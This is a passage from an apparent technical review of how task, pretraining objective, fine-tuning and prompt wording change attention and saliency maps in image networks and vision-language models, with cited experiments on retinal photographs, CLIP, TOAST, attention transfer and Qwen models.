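Two other studies found similar maps for related labels. *Prediction of age and brachial-ankle pulse-wave velocity using ultra-wide-field pseudo-color images* compared maps for age with maps for a measure of arterial stiffness, using photographs that cover most of the retina. Both sets of maps concentrated on the central part at the back of the eye, including the optic disc and the main vessels. In *Vision transformer-based stratification of pre/diabetic and pre/hypertensive patients from retinal photographs*, the maps for diabetes and for high blood pressure both fell mainly on the large vessels, with some extra emphasis around the optic disc for blood pressure.

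A different region was important for predicting refractive error, which determines the strength of glasses a person needs and is less connected to the circulation. *Deep learning for predicting refractive error from retinal fundus images* identified the fovea, the small pit responsible for the sharpest vision, as one of the most important areas. The study tested its model partly on UK Biobank photographs, as Poplin and colleagues did.

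Age and cognition do not follow this pattern, which makes it harder to interpret. The two are closely related, and a network could estimate cognition partly by estimating age. In that case, the cognition maps should have highlighted at least some vessels, but Corbin and Lesage found vessels highlighted on none of the 100 maps. Either the optic disc contains separate information about cognition, or the maps miss some of what the network used.

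It is also unclear how consistently a label is tied to particular regions. According to a review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, two studies of sex prediction highlighted the optic disc and vessels, while a third also highlighted the fovea. In people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that maps for women mostly highlighted the macula, the central area around the fovea, and largely left out the optic disc, while maps for men highlighted the disc and the outer vessels. Poplin and colleagues' table might have led readers to expect the disc to be highlighted for both sexes.

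The saliency maps for age also vary between studies. The optic disc was highlighted on 33% of the maps in Poplin and colleagues' study and on 1% in the Canadian one. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues, 2026), the maps from a vision transformer trained on UK Biobank centred on the macula and the disc. These studies differ in their patients, networks and mapping methods, so comparing labels within one study is more informative than any general rule that networks predict age from the vessels or sex from the optic disc.

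### Age prediction without blood vessels

Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction*, trained one copy of ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, on age and another on sex, using 216,866 photographs of people without high blood pressure, diabetes or a history of smoking. The age maps mainly marked the vessels, while the sex maps marked the fovea, the optic disc and the vessels. To check whether the vessels were needed for a task, the researchers also removed them from images.

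Kim and colleagues then located the vessels with a separate network and painted over them with colours from the surrounding tissue. They did this to every training and test image and retrained both networks. The average error for age rose only from 3.06 to 3.19 years. A table in the paper lists much larger errors after the change, but they are identical to the figures for smokers, which suggests a copying mistake. The share of predictions within five years of the true age supports the 3.19 figure, since it fell only from 87.8% to 86.4% for people aged 30 to 59.

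Erasing the vessels impaired sex prediction far more, lowering its AUC from 0.97 to 0.68. When Kim and colleagues erased the fovea instead, the AUC fell to 0.88. So the task whose maps highlighted the vessels most clearly depended on them less.

The original age network may still have used the vessels, because retraining let the new network find other signs of age, and the retina evidently has plenty. The new maps still concentrated on the area where the main vessels had been. The repainted strips may have kept traces of the vessels, or the neighbouring tissue may itself change with age. In either case, a map that marks "vessels" may show the right area without showing which feature there the network uses.

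### Predicting gaze and naming scenes

The medical studies compare labels that describe the same patient. He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, compared two quite different tasks on everyday photographs, using the same images and starting weights for both. They wanted to know whether the new task or the new set of photographs changes a network when researchers adapt it to predict where people look.

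In their experiment, He and colleagues started with VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained to recognise objects, and 6,107 photographs that came with both gaze data and a label for the type of scene. They trained one copy of the network to predict gaze and another to assign each photograph to one of 26 scene types. In both copies, they retrained only the last convolutional layer and the new output layers on top of it. If the photographs had caused the change, the two copies should have changed in similar ways.

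To measure the change, they looked at the last convolutional layer's 512 activation maps, each of which shows how strongly one learned feature responds at every position. They scored these maps on regions that people had looked at, sorted by hand into 12 categories such as heads, text and vehicles. The score was NSS, where 0 is chance level. For each category, they averaged the ten activation maps that scored highest. These are the results for five of the categories:

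| Region people looked at | Before retraining | Retrained to predict gaze | Retrained to name scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human heads | 1.21 | 2.51 | 0.47 |
| Animal heads | 2.04 | 2.32 | 1.54 |
| Vehicles | 1.53 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| Symbols | 1.07 | 1.74 | 0.61 |
| Text | 1.10 | 1.44 | 0.83 |

The two copies changed in opposite directions in all 12 categories. Before retraining, two of the 512 activation maps had an NSS above 1.5 for human heads. Afterwards, 44 did in the gaze copy and none did in the scene copy. He et al. conclude that the task caused most of the change, and the opposite directions show at least that the photographs were not the only cause.

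The rise in the gaze copy was nearly guaranteed, because training directly rewarded a high NSS for its predicted gaze map. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the rise, since the gaze data used for scoring seem to have come from a separate set of 700 photographs. The fall in the scene copy is more informative, because nothing in its training penalised a response to heads. Presumably, faces were of little help in telling a kitchen from a street.

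The two copies have the same architecture only up to the last convolutional layer. Their output layers also differed, which may account for part of the contrast. In the gaze copy, the output at each position is a weighted sum of the 512 features at that position, so the retrained layer has to respond where people look. The scene copy has three more layers that combine information from the whole image, so the responses in its last convolutional layer don't have to match the location of any particular object.

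Activation maps are not attention weights. A feature can respond strongly to a head but have little effect on the output if later layers give it a small weight. Averaging the ten best maps also leaves out the other 502. Because He and colleagues scored only regions that people had looked at, the results show that the scene copy responded less to heads and vehicles, but not what it responded to instead. When they averaged all 512 maps of the scene copy, the NSS against human gaze was 0.12 for photographs it classified correctly and 0.11 for those it got wrong.

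He and colleagues trained each copy once, so they don't report how much the scores vary between networks trained on the same task. An earlier experiment in their paper allows a rough comparison, because they retrained the same layer of the same pretrained network to predict gaze, but on a larger set of 10,000 photographs. The score for human heads was 2.61, compared with 2.51 in the later experiment. In these experiments, changing the task had a larger effect than changing the training photographs. The two gaze-trained networks differed by at most 0.31 in any of the 12 categories, while the gaze and scene copies differed by at least 0.46 in every category and by 2.04 for human heads. Two runs from the same starting weights can't show the full range of same-task variation, though, and there is no second run for scene naming.

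## Pretrained networks and how far fine-tuning moves their attention

Most image networks start from pretrained weights, as did the two copies of VGG-16 that He and colleagues retrained for gaze and for scenes. A fine-tuned network's attention map can therefore reflect both its pretraining objective and its later task. To separate the two, we need to know where the network attended after pretraining and how much fine-tuning changed that.

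### Six pretraining objectives in one architecture

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six published networks that share an architecture, the base vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, but were pretrained with different objectives. One network learned to predict category labels, and another, CLIP, learned to match photographs with their captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph, which requires no labels. Walmer and colleagues call these two networks contrastive. MAE and BEiT learned to reconstruct hidden patches, which made up about 75% of each image for MAE and 40% for BEiT.

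The researchers ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through each network and averaged the summary token's attention maps, head by head. Clear differences appeared in the middle and late layers:

| Objective | Networks | Average maps in the later layers | Range of attention in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or captions | Supervised, CLIP | Scattered bright patches in a pattern that repeats across heads | Long |
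| Matching crops | DINO, MoCo-v3 | A blob in the centre | Long |
| Reconstruction | MAE, BEiT | Varied, covering more of the image | Mixed |

The contrastive networks' heads tend to follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the middle, so the central blobs don't mean that these networks ignore the content of the image. The varied maps of MAE and BEiT make sense because these networks had to reconstruct every part of the image.

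The last column of the table rests on a measure called average attention distance. If patch i gives weight αᵢⱼ to patch j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them on an image scaled to 1 × 1, then

Dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

and a head's score is the average of Dᵢ over all patches. A patch that splits its attention evenly between itself and a patch half an image away has a distance of 0.25. In all six networks, the distance was fairly large in the first layers and fell around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the supervised, CLIP and contrastive networks but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT.

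Walmer and colleagues also compared the summary token's maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects, using the best-matching head in each layer. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in every network, so all six objectives produced heads that could pick out the main object in fairly early layers. The overlap dropped around the middle layers of the supervised network and CLIP, where the scattered patterns appeared. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT produced maps about as good as DINO's, which were already well known for outlining objects.

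A network can perform well even when its late maps miss the object. The supervised network's features kept improving in the same layers where its maps lost their spatial meaning. With the last layer's features, a simple nearest-neighbour method classified 83.8% of ImageNet images correctly, the best result of the six, although this network had also trained on ImageNet's labels. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers parse the scene and the late layers compute the answer.

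Some behaviour didn't depend on the objective. All six networks had heads in which each patch attends to a neighbour in a fixed direction, such as the one just above it. Transformers have to learn to detect such arrangements, which convolutional networks can do by design.

The networks differed in their training data as well as their objectives, which weakens the comparison. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and the supervised network started on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than the standard ImageNet set used for the other four. These two networks, which had the most training data, are also the two with scattered late maps. In a wider set of 20 models, Walmer and colleagues found that changes in network size and patch size had little effect on the order of local and global attention, so size is an unlikely explanation, but the difference in training data remains a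 possible one.

### Evidence from newer comparisons

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. They used boxes around the main objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs to score how well the last layer's attention locates those objects. DINO scored 79.9% and DeiT, a supervised network, scored 51.6%. Both are base-sized transformers trained on the standard ImageNet images, so differences in size or training images don't explain the 28-point gap. But their training recipes differ in other ways, such as how they crop and distort the images.

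DINOv2, a successor trained without labels on a larger collection, scored 69.8%, and CLIP scored 68.9%. CLIP did much better here than its scattered maps in the earlier study suggested, perhaps because the scoring method was different. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) used attention maps to segment objects and found that DINOv2 did clearly better than CLIP and DeiT III, a later supervised network. Artefact patches, which attract a lot of attention without showing anything relevant, badly degraded the maps of CLIP and DeiT III.

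*Objects as Addresses* (2026) studied individual attention heads that link patches of the same object. An intervention that reversed such a head's preference in DINOv2 also did so in most of the other networks, including MAE and CLIP. In the supervised network, the selected head shifted less and kept its preference. But when the researchers re-split the data, the selection rule chose another head more often, and that head behaved more like those in the other networks. A comparison of one head per network can therefore depend heavily on which head the analyst picks.

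Attention can also differ between networks pretrained with the same objective. *Growing to See* (2026) tested a form of pretraining that uses less compute and grows the network during training. With the objective of DINOv3, the next model in the DINO series, the grown networks moved from local to global attention at an earlier layer than the ordinary version. Differences in attention between published networks therefore can't all be attributed to their objectives.

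### Fine-tuning CLIP at matched learning rates

Some of the most detailed measurements of fine-tuning come from Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*. Xia compared full fine-tuning, which updates the whole image encoder, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

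W′ = W + BA

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768. Training then adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2% as many.

Researchers often train the two methods at different learning rates, which set the size of each update. This makes it hard to tell whether the method or the update size changed the attention. Xia tested both methods on two tasks, classifying satellite images (EuroSAT) and breeds of cats and dogs (Oxford-IIIT Pets). Both methods used the same four learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with five random starts for each setting, for a total of 80 runs.

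Xia defines attention drift as the percentage change, relative to the pretrained network, in how the summary token spreads its attention over the patches. The main measure is entropy. Another, ERF@0.95, is the share of patches needed to account for 95% of the attention. Two others describe how concentrated the weights are and how much the heads differ.

A small percentage change in entropy can mean a sizeable change in how spread out attention is, because entropy is logarithmic. A map with an entropy of 5 bits is as spread out as one with equal weights on 2⁵ = 32 patches. A drop of 4%, to 4.8 bits, corresponds to about 28 patches, and a drop of 20%, to 4 bits, corresponds to 16. The version of CLIP in this study divides an image into 49 patches.

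These are averages over all learning rates and random starts. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images that CLIP can classify from the category names alone. The pretrained network scored 60.22%.

| Task | Method | Change in entropy | Change in ERF@0.95 | Accuracy on the task | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full | −0.47% | −1.97% | 98.96% | 11.28% |
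| Satellite images | LoRA | +1.18% | +1.55% | 96.59% | 45.13% |
| Pets | Full | −2.32% | −5.18% | 88.94% | 8.54% |
| Pets | LoRA | −0.33% | −1.44% | 70.76% | 58.01% |

The learning rate had a strong effect that is not visible in the averages. Full fine-tuning on satellite images raised the entropy by 1.83% at the lowest rate and lowered it by 3.99% at the highest, so the two changes partly cancel in the average. LoRA's poor average on pets is largely due to the lowest rate, where it reached only 19.13% accuracy. At the highest rate, it reached 91.91%, slightly better than the best result for full fine-tuning (91.20%), and its entropy fell by only 0.75%. So a network could learn the pet task well with little change in how widely it spread its attention.

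Results also differed by task. Full fine-tuning widened attention for satellite images at the lowest learning rate but narrowed it for pets at every rate. All these runs began from the same weights. However, Xia measured each network on images from its own task, so the difference could come from the task, the images or both. Entropy also ignores location, so a network could move all its attention from a cat's ears to its paws without any measured drift.

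Networks that kept broader attention tended to retain more of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, with a correlation of 0.61 for the satellite runs and 0.90 for the pet runs. A high learning rate changes many parts of a network at once, so it could narrow attention and lower accuracy without one causing the other. Xia treats drift as a sign of how much of the pretrained network survives and doesn't claim that it explains the loss of accuracy.

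### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting measured location as well as spread, using attribution maps of convolutional networks. In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (2026), they report that the highlighted areas stayed in roughly the same place during fine-tuning, while their finer structure changed by an amount that depended on the architecture. Their position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same design.

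Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the new output layers. For the next ten, they also trained some of the pretrained layers. They then compared maps from epoch 8 with maps from epoch 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so changes in the maps can't be due to corrected mistakes.

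The maps come from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM uses a separate gradient at each position, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map an overall weight. The shift in the table is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, as a percentage of the image's diagonal. Overlap compares the areas where each map exceeds 20% of its maximum.

| Network | Mapping method | Shift of the centre | Overlap | Correlation |
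|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | LayerCAM | 9.6% | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| ResNet50V2 | LayerCAM | 10.1% | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| InceptionV3 | LayerCAM | 9.0% | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++ | 10.0% | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | Grad-CAM++ | 13.8% | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++ | 13.6% | 0.643 | 0.386 |

These shifts are larger than "stable" suggests. On a square image, they are 13% to 20% of the width, which could matter for a small lesion. The centre of mass can also stay in place while the map changes completely, for example if one bright spot in the middle splits into two at the sides.

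The ranking of the networks depends on the mapping method. By overlap, InceptionV3 changed least with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 changed least with Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3's maps of COVID-19 cases, the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. The ranking also depends on the measure, since InceptionV3 has both the highest overlap and the lowest correlation in the table.

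The overlap scores are hard to judge too, because a 20% cutoff can leave large areas selected, and two random selections of 80% of an image overlap by 0.67. The averages also give rare diseases extra weight. Tuberculosis makes up 4.2% of the test images, or about 140, but more than half of each average.

The five labels were the same throughout, so these results don't isolate an effect of the task, but they show that maps can change when a network continues training on the same task. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) found something similar in networks that adapted to new tissue images after deployment. The highlighted areas split, moved or grew, even on the same image. With one adaptation method, a stability score fell from 0.890 after one step to 0.864 after eight. The training images can matter too. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of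 Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on blurred images may lead to more focused attention, while fine-tuning on noisy images seems to change attention less.

### Later layers usually move most

In Xia's study, full fine-tuning at high learning rates reduced entropy most in the later layers. For the pet task at the highest rate, entropy in the last layer fell by 20.29% with full fine-tuning and by 11.53% with LoRA. The average drop across all layers was much smaller, so a study that reports only averages can miss most of the change. Plotting only the last layer, as many studies do, can overstate how much fine-tuning disrupted the network as a whole.

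The depth at which attention starts to change may depend on the task. The clearest example is *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which compared attention before and after fine-tuning in transformers that process recordings of brain activity, not images. Attention in the early layers was nearly identical. In one model, the attention maps diverged consistently from layer 16 onward for a movement task and from layer 6 onward for a task in which people imagined moving. A third task, labelled "Eyes", had no clear point of divergence.

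The training procedure can also limit how much the early layers change, because researchers often fine-tune vision transformers with smaller updates in the early layers than in the later ones. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, cite this practice to explain why a network's early features hardly changed when they fine-tuned it. Early layers trained this way may stay nearly the same even if different ones would suit the task better.

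### Sending a task signal back through the network

If fine-tuning leaves much of the attention pattern in place, the pattern might not suit the new task. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2023), in *TOAST*, argue that this often happens. In their examples, a network fine-tuned to identify birds has noisy attention maps that often miss the bird. Their method, Top-Down Attention Steering, leaves the pretrained network frozen and adds a trainable feedback path. Processing an image takes four steps:

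1. The image passes through the frozen network, which produces an output vector zᵢ for each position.
2. A selection module computes z̃ᵢ = P · sim(zᵢ, ξ) · zᵢ. Here ξ is a learned vector that represents the task, and sim is the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. Positions that don't match the task vector fade out. The learned matrix P then adjusts which features count at the remaining positions.
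3. The selected vectors travel back through a series of linear layers, which produce a signal Xᵗᵈ for each attention layer.
4. The image passes through the frozen network again, and each attention layer adds its signal to the input from which it computes the values.

With X as a layer's ordinary input, the second pass uses

Q = W_Q X, K = W_K X, V = W_V (X + Xᵗᵈ)

The signal therefore does not directly affect the attention weights of the layer that receives it. In the first layer, X is the same in both passes, so the attention weights are too, and only the information the patches pass on changes. This information becomes part of the input to the second layer, whose queries and keys can then change. By the last layer, whose maps the paper shows, the changes have had eleven layers to build up.

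Shi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets that require fine distinctions, such as between species of birds or models of cars. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | New output layer only | Full fine-tuning | TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.8 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Birds (second set) | 47.3 | 60.2 | 75.2 |
| Flowers | 81.7 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Dogs | 97.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
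| Cars | 60.3 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Average | 72.8 | 81.1 | 86.2 |

More than half of the 5.1-point gain comes from the second bird dataset. Full fine-tuning did unusually badly there, and LoRA also beat it by 11 points. On the other four datasets, TOAST beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.7 points.

The method also had an extra stage that trained the feedback path on ImageNet before it learned each task. Without this stage, average accuracy was 81.9%, only 0.8 points above full fine-tuning. Most of the advantage therefore depends on good starting weights for the feedback path.

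Another test suggests that TOAST's gain came more from what the network extracted at each position than from which positions it favoured. Removing the selection of positions lowered the average from 86.2% to 82.8%, while removing the selection of features and freezing the feedback path lowered it to 74.7%. Shi and colleagues infer that, even at the right position, the pretrained network usually emphasises features that the new task doesn't need.

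The fine-tuned networks, including the bird network, may have inherited their noisy maps from pretraining rather than acquired them through a failure of fine-tuning. TOAST's default network had learned to classify ImageNet images, and Walmer and colleagues found that when a network is trained on labels, the maps from its late layers lose spatial meaning while its features keep improving.

TOAST beat the alternatives on 11 of 18 further datasets but did less well on specialised images and on tasks about the structure of a scene. For segmentation, it scored 80.44 on one dataset and 45.11 on another, compared with 82.05 and 47.89 for full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues suggest that the frozen network lacks some features these tasks need. TOAST also runs the network twice, which roughly doubles the computation.

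### Copying attention into a new network

Li and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of pretraining comes from attention alone. Their teacher was a large 24-layer vision transformer, pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE) to reconstruct hidden patches. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights and had to learn to classify ImageNet images.

In the version called attention copy, each image passes through both networks. At every layer, the student uses the teacher's attention weights in place of its own. The student learns everything else, including the values. The teacher stays frozen, so its attention never adapts to the classification task.

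In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights. Training penalises classification errors and also the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, measured by cross-entropy:

L = L_task + λ Σ H(A_student, A_teacher)

The sum runs over heads and layers, and λ sets how strongly the student must imitate the teacher. The student can deviate where that helps with the task, and it doesn't need the teacher after training.

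| How the network learned | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Copying attention from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Copying attention from the pretrained teacher | 85.1% |
| Copying attention from a fine-tuned teacher | 85.6% |
| Attention distillation from the pretrained teacher | 85.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all pretrained weights | 85.7% |

Copying the pretrained attention closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and distillation closed all of it. The result for the untrained teacher shows that arbitrary attention patterns don't help. Attention from later layers was more useful than attention from early ones, and copying the last 15 of 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit.

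The students might have succeeded by rebuilding the teacher's features, so Li and colleagues checked for this in two ways. By a standard similarity measure, the students' features differed from those of a fine-tuned MAE about as much as the features of a network trained from scratch did. The researchers also averaged the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network, which raised accuracy to 86.3%. Averaging would not have helped if the two networks had made the same mistakes.

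The exact match with fine-tuning did not hold in every case. With MoCo-v3 as the teacher, fine-tuning reached 84.0%, distillation 83.3% and copying 82.5%. Copying was worse than training from scratch in this case, and slightly worse with a smaller, base-sized MAE (82.0% versus 82.5%).

Distillation fell further behind fine-tuning when the new images differed from the pretraining images. On three versions of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it scored 3.8 to 6.6 points lower. It was also less accurate than fine-tuning on unusual ImageNet-style images such as sketches, though the two methods had tied on ordinary ones. In object detection, fine-tuning gained 7.2 points over training from scratch, while distillation gained 4.5.

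Qin and colleagues later tried 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer, with a shorter training schedule. Seven families helped a standard student, and four, including CLIP and DINOv2, made it worse. Distillation from a small supervised DeiT teacher raised the student's accuracy from 63.1% to 75.6%, while a DINOv2 teacher of the same size lowered it to 61.7%. The four families have components that the standard student lacks, such as extra scaling steps. When Qin and colleagues added these components to the student, with random starting values, all four teachers they tested helped it. Attention patterns thus seem to depend on the architecture in which they developed.

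### Why the two results are compatible

Shi and colleagues conclude that redirecting attention is the key to learning a new task, while Li and colleagues find that attention learned for another objective is often good enough. These can both be true, because a pattern of attention can be sufficient for the usual accuracy and still leave room for improvement. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues gained 0.5 points by copying attention from a teacher already fine-tuned for the task instead of from the pretrained teacher, which gives an idea of how much room there was.

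The experiments also differed in what training could change. Li and colleagues' student network was given its attention, but had over a million labelled images from which to learn features that worked with it. TOAST couldn't change the frozen network's features and had only about 10,000 training images per dataset, so a signal about which features mattered was more useful.

Their results agree most on tasks that require fine distinctions in new images. TOAST gained most on such tasks, and attention transfer fell well short of fine-tuning on iNaturalist. Li and colleagues suspect that the pretrained attention didn't suit those photographs. The student may instead have done worse because it lacked the pretrained features, which fine-tuning keeps and attention transfer discards. Copying attention from a teacher fine-tuned on iNaturalist would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues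 report that test only for ImageNet.

The papers differ on whether attention needs to fall on the object. Shi and colleagues treat maps that miss the bird as a fault to correct. Qin and colleagues report object-location scores for four networks. DeiT scored lowest, yet its family was among the successful teachers, while DINOv2 and CLIP scored higher but failed with a standard student. DeiT had the advantage of having already learned to classify ImageNet images, but its attention was clearly useful for that task even though it often didn't outline the object.

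## Instructions and questions in vision-language models

Unlike fine-tuning, which gives each task its own weights, a vision-language model receives the task as text, so researchers can change the task by editing a sentence while the image and the network stay the same. Any change in the attention map then can't be due to differences in training data or random starting values, which complicate comparisons between separately trained networks.

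### How a question reaches the image

In most vision-language models, the question affects processing only in the language model's layers, which operate on tokens, vectors that each represent a word or part of a word. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) studied models whose connector produces image tokens in the same format. The image tokens come first in the sequence, followed by the question and a token that starts the answer.

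LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, turns a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. In every layer of the language model, each question token compares its query with the keys of all 576 image tokens and of the text before it. The image tokens do not depend on the question, because they come before it.

Some connectors make the map harder to compute. BLIP-2, an older model, compresses all the patches into 32 image tokens, so each token mixes information from many parts of the image. To recover a map of the image, Zhang and colleagues combine two sets of attention weights. If the answer token gives weight aₜ to image token t, and that token gave weight bₜᵥ to patch v, the patch's total weight is

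Aᵥ = Σₜ aₜ bₜᵥ

*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* points out that the connector in InstructBLIP, a related model, also receives the instruction. A question can therefore change both sets of weights in that model.

### Four prompts for the same image

*TaskVICL* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the task changes attention. It used 300 images from each of five datasets and gave each image to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 36 language layers, under four prompts. One asked the model to classify the main object, for example by naming a bird's species. Another asked about the context, a third asked for a general description, and the last contained no question.

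Wang and colleagues outlined the object in each image before they extracted any attention weights, and used the same outline for all four prompts. They measured attention from the final position of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its first answer token. The measure is a density:

D = Σ rᵥpᵥ / (Σ rᵥ / V)

Here V is the number of image tokens, pᵥ is the share of the image's attention that falls on token v, and rᵥ is the fraction of that token's area inside the outline. The density is the object's share of the attention divided by its share of the area, so evenly spread attention gives a density of 1.

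Suppose an image has four tokens with attention shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the object covers all of the first token and half of the second. The object then receives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the attention and occupies 1.5/4 = 0.375 of the area, so the density D is 0.6/0.375 = 1.6. The shares add up to 1, so D doesn't change if the model attends less to the image as a whole.

| Images | Classify the object | Ask about the context | General description | No question |
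|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.585 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.844 | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Dogs | 1.076 | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.643 |
| Pets | 1.056 | 0.451 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Mixed objects (NICO++) | 0.970 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.523 |

The classification prompt gave the highest density on all five datasets, 1.7 to 2.3 times the density for the context question. Its density was higher than the context question's on at least 95% of the images in each dataset, so a few unusual images can't explain the result. The context question gave a slightly lower density than no question at all, a much smaller change than the increase from the classification prompt. This suggests that the context question moved some attention away from the object.

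Even with the classification prompt, the density was below 1 on three of the five datasets, meaning that the object received less attention than expected from its area alone. But these figures are averages over all 36 layers, and the prompts produced clearly different densities only after about layer 18. In the later layers, the density for the classification prompt was above 1 on every dataset except aircraft.

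Besides setting a different task, the classification prompt lists every permitted answer, which for the bird images means 200 species. These names may cause some of the extra attention to the bird. A context question with an equally long list of answers would help to separate their effect from that of the task.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the list by itself conveys much of the task. They used the model's internal states to find similar images, which then served as worked examples in the prompt. On birds, accuracy was 46.3% when the states came from a request for a brief description, 69.2% when the researchers added the list of species to that request, and 81.5% with the full classification prompt. The experiment measured how useful the internal states were, not attention.

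### The same question in open and closed form

Changing the form of a question can shift attention even when the answer depends on the same part of the image. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote each question in open, yes/no and multiple-choice forms. For example, "What is the chair made of?" could become "Is the chair made of leather?" or a choice between leather, fabric, wood and plastic. They used 10,000 questions from GQA, a general set about photographs, and about 300 from V\*, which covers small details in high-resolution images. Both sets mark the relevant object with a box.

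GPT-5.1 did most of the rewriting. Human raters judged between 92% and 97% of the sampled rewrites correct, depending on the type of conversion. However, some yes/no versions mention a wrong answer, which could itself direct attention to a different place. For example, the question may ask whether a tap is on the right when it is on the left.

Fan and colleagues measured attention with a version of attention rollout that corrects for later tokens being able to attend to more positions than earlier ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention inside the box was 19% for open GQA questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V\*, the share for yes/no and multiple-choice questions was roughly half that for open questions. The model also gave less attention to the image overall when questions were closed, and spread that attention more widely.

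Changing the wording of the question while keeping the answer-format instruction fixed produced about three times as much variation in attention as changing only the instruction, such as "Answer with Yes or No". Four other families of models showed a similar drop in attention inside the box for closed questions. One of them, Gemma3, sometimes attended more to the image as a whole for yes/no questions than for open ones.

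These shifts might be harmless, since a yes/no question could require less visual detail. To test this, Fan and colleagues altered the attention weights while the model answered closed questions. One intervention multiplied the weight on all image tokens by the ratio between the open and closed versions, and reduced the weight on text to compensate. With a ratio of 1.5, image tokens that held 20% of the attention would hold 30%. The other intervention moved attention into the box from the rest of the image without changing the image's total. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

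| Intervention | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple choice | GQA, both closed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | About +0.2 |
| More attention inside the box | +2.0 | +2.9 | About +1.3 |

The weights therefore have some causal influence on the answers. But the second intervention uses boxes drawn by people, which give the model the location of the relevant object. The boxes might help with open questions too, in which case the gain wouldn't be evidence that the closed form had caused the errors. The gain of 2.9 points on 300 questions is also only about nine answers.

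In a further experiment without the boxes, Fan and colleagues added eight learned vectors to the prompt. They trained the vectors both to make attention for closed questions resemble attention for open ones and to produce correct answers. Accuracy on V\* rose from 67.0% to 69.5%. When they trained the vectors only on answers, accuracy was 65.7%, so the gain on this test seems to depend on training the attention. But on a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, training on both lowered the same model's accuracy from 71.5% to 68.8%.

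Fan and colleagues call the shift in attention the main cause of errors on closed questions, but these results don't establish that. Qwen2.5-VL and two other models each failed on a closed version of more than 15% of the GQA questions they had answered correctly in open form. That figure counts only changes from right to wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with a net gain in accuracy, but gains of one to three points are small enough that other causes may also contribute. The form of a question can also make a model favour certain answers, such as "yes", regardless of where the model attends.

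### Dividing by a general description

A raw attention map combines the effect of the question with the pull of patches that receive a lot of attention whatever the prompt. Zhang and colleagues try to remove this common part by running the same image twice, once with the question q and once with the instruction q′, "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the first map by the second, patch by patch:

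A_rel(x, q) = A(x, q) / A(x, q′)

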